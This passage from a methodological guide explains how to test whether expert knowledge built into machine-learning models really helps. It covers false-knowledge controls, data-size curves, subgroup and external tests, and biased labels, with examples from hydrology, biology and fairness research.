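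Adding false knowledge on purpose can also test whether training discards an expert's mistakes. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 random links to a network of known interactions within cells. Training weakened the false links more than the real ones, provided the penalty on large weights was strong enough. The researchers consider passing this test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model. A mistaken link that agrees with a fault in the data is harder to discard than a random one, because keeping it would reduce the training loss.

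A good control changes only the content of the knowledge. For a skill table, the developer can shuffle the skills among questions while keeping the number of skills per question the same. For Responsible-DKT, three wrong answers on one skill could activate the "not mastered" rule for another, randomly chosen skill. Several shuffles are better than one because a single shuffle may be unusually good or bad by chance.

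### Accuracy against training-set size

The developer can then train all three versions (with real knowledge, false knowledge and none) on, say, 10%, 30% and 100% of the data. If the real knowledge makes up for missing examples, the advantage of the version that uses it should shrink as the data grow. A shrinking advantage over the version without knowledge does not show that the knowledge is correct, because regularization also matters less with more data. The advantage over the version with false knowledge is better evidence that the knowledge is correct.

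Knowledge that corrects a systematic bias can remain useful as the data grows. The correction for the faulty answer key still helped with 10,000 pupils, while the teacher's prior had lost its effect by then. This lasting benefit is visible only when the model is tested on correct labels. If an advantage persists on the recorded labels, it may come from a better design or an extra input in the new version.

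The smallest training set should still be large enough for the model to learn something. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* found in simulations that small samples and weak signals limited networks built from gene pathways. A tie between versions of a model at the smallest size may therefore mean only that they all failed to learn.

### Results by subgroup

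An average can hide a group of cases for which the knowledge is wrong. In the British river study, the median NSE of the realistic hybrid was only 0.03 below that of the LSTM, but the hybrid did worse than a constant forecast of the average flow in 44 basins, compared with three for the LSTM. The water-store model alone also did worst in 37 of those 44, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspected that the input data were faulty and that the hybrid could not correct them because it has to conserve water.

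For classifiers, the true-positive rate in each group is especially informative, because it fell most for the disadvantaged group in the label-error experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*.

Small groups allow only rough comparisons. If two models disagree on 10% of 300 cases, a study has 80% power to detect a difference only if it is about five percentage points or more. Developers should choose the groups before looking at the results. If they compare the models in 20 groups and the knowledge has no effect, on average one group will show a significant difference at the 5% level.

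### An external test set

An external test set can reveal a benefit that doesn't appear on the original data, as when the clinicians' ratings improved predictions only for later patients or at another hospital. But the picture study shows that a gain on unfamiliar data can come from a general weakening of the patterns the model learned, so the version with false knowledge should be tested on the external data too. Either the expert knowledge or this general weakening could lower accuracy on the original data while raising it elsewhere.

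The external data should also include the conditions in which the knowledge is supposed to help. Laws of water flow, for example, ought to help most in floods larger than any in the training data. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found that a hybrid model and an LSTM performed similarly in most cases. The hybrid had slightly lower errors in the most extreme floods, an advantage that an average over ordinary days would have hidden.

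### Labels that do not share the fault

An external test set doesn't help if it comes from a school that uses the same faulty answer key. Suppose that, of 100 pupils who answer the question about one half, 50 write "0.5", 20 write "1/2" and 30 are wrong. One marking program has learned the key's error, while another recognizes every right answer.

| Program | Accuracy against the faulty key | Accuracy against correct marks |
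|---|---|---|
| Learned the key's error | 100% | 80% |
| Recognizes every right answer | 80% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the faulty key would choose the worse program.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) observed this reversal in *ABCFair*, using records of 856 pupils. The records included both the actual results and people's guesses, based on each pupil's details, about whether the pupil would pass. The researchers trained models on the guesses, using various methods to reduce differences between groups. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against other guesses but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods that best balanced fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. *ProbLog4Fairness* found a similar reversal on the same pupils, with competing methods appearing better than its own only when tested against the biased labels.

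*How to be fair?* (2024) argues that fairness and accuracy appear to conflict only because researchers usually measure both on biased data. However, the pupil records are a small data set, and the actual results may also be somewhat biased.

### When no correct labels exist

An expert can create a small set of correct labels. To compare two classifiers' accuracy, the expert need only check the cases on which they disagree, because cases on which they agree do not affect the difference. For the 2,700 cases calculated earlier, that means about 135 checks. The expert should not see the recorded label or know which model gave which answer. To find mistakes that both models share, the expert must also check a random sample of the cases on which they agree. A large bias takes even less work to detect. The two marking programs disagree on a fifth of all answers, always in the same direction, so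 about 40 randomly chosen scripts would usually be enough to detect the bias.

Developers can also alter cases in ways that have a known effect. If someone rewrites "0.5" as "1/2" in a correct script, the mark should stay the same. *HydroTuring* (2026) applies 37 tests of this kind to river models. Only 11 of them could be used on a widely used type of LSTM flood model, because it outputs only river flow and runoff. The model failed every test that took its inputs outside the range of its training data, but passed others, such as producing more runoff from a wetter basin. Altered cases can reveal a broken rule, but they do not measure accuracy on ordinary cases.

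In a simulation, the developer starts with labels that are correct by design, adds a fault and trains the model with and without the injected knowledge. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) did this for methods that repair labels, testing them on the corrupted labels and the originals. A simulation covers only the faults its designer thought of. *ProbLog4Fairness* fell further short of the best achievable result on the real pupil data, probably because those data contained biases its assumptions left out.

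### Matching results to causes

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Real and false knowledge help equally | Regularization, or knowledge that reached the model in damaged form | Check a sample of what the model received, then try a simpler penalty |
| Real knowledge beats false knowledge, but only with little data | The knowledge replaces missing examples | Keep it for small groups and new courses |
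| The advantage on recorded labels persists as data grow | A better design or an extra input | Remove the new parts one at a time |
| Accuracy falls on familiar data and rises on external data | The knowledge removed a local pattern, or training weakened all patterns | Test the false version on the external data |
| The average is stable but one group does much worse | The knowledge is wrong for that group, or its records are faulty | Inspect the group's records and ask an expert about exceptions |
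| Accuracy falls on recorded labels and rises on independent ones | The recorded labels are biased | Correct the labels and choose settings on the independent ones |
| No version differs from the others | The test is too small, or a flexible part of the model cancels the knowledge | Calculate the sample size, then limit the flexible part and retrain |
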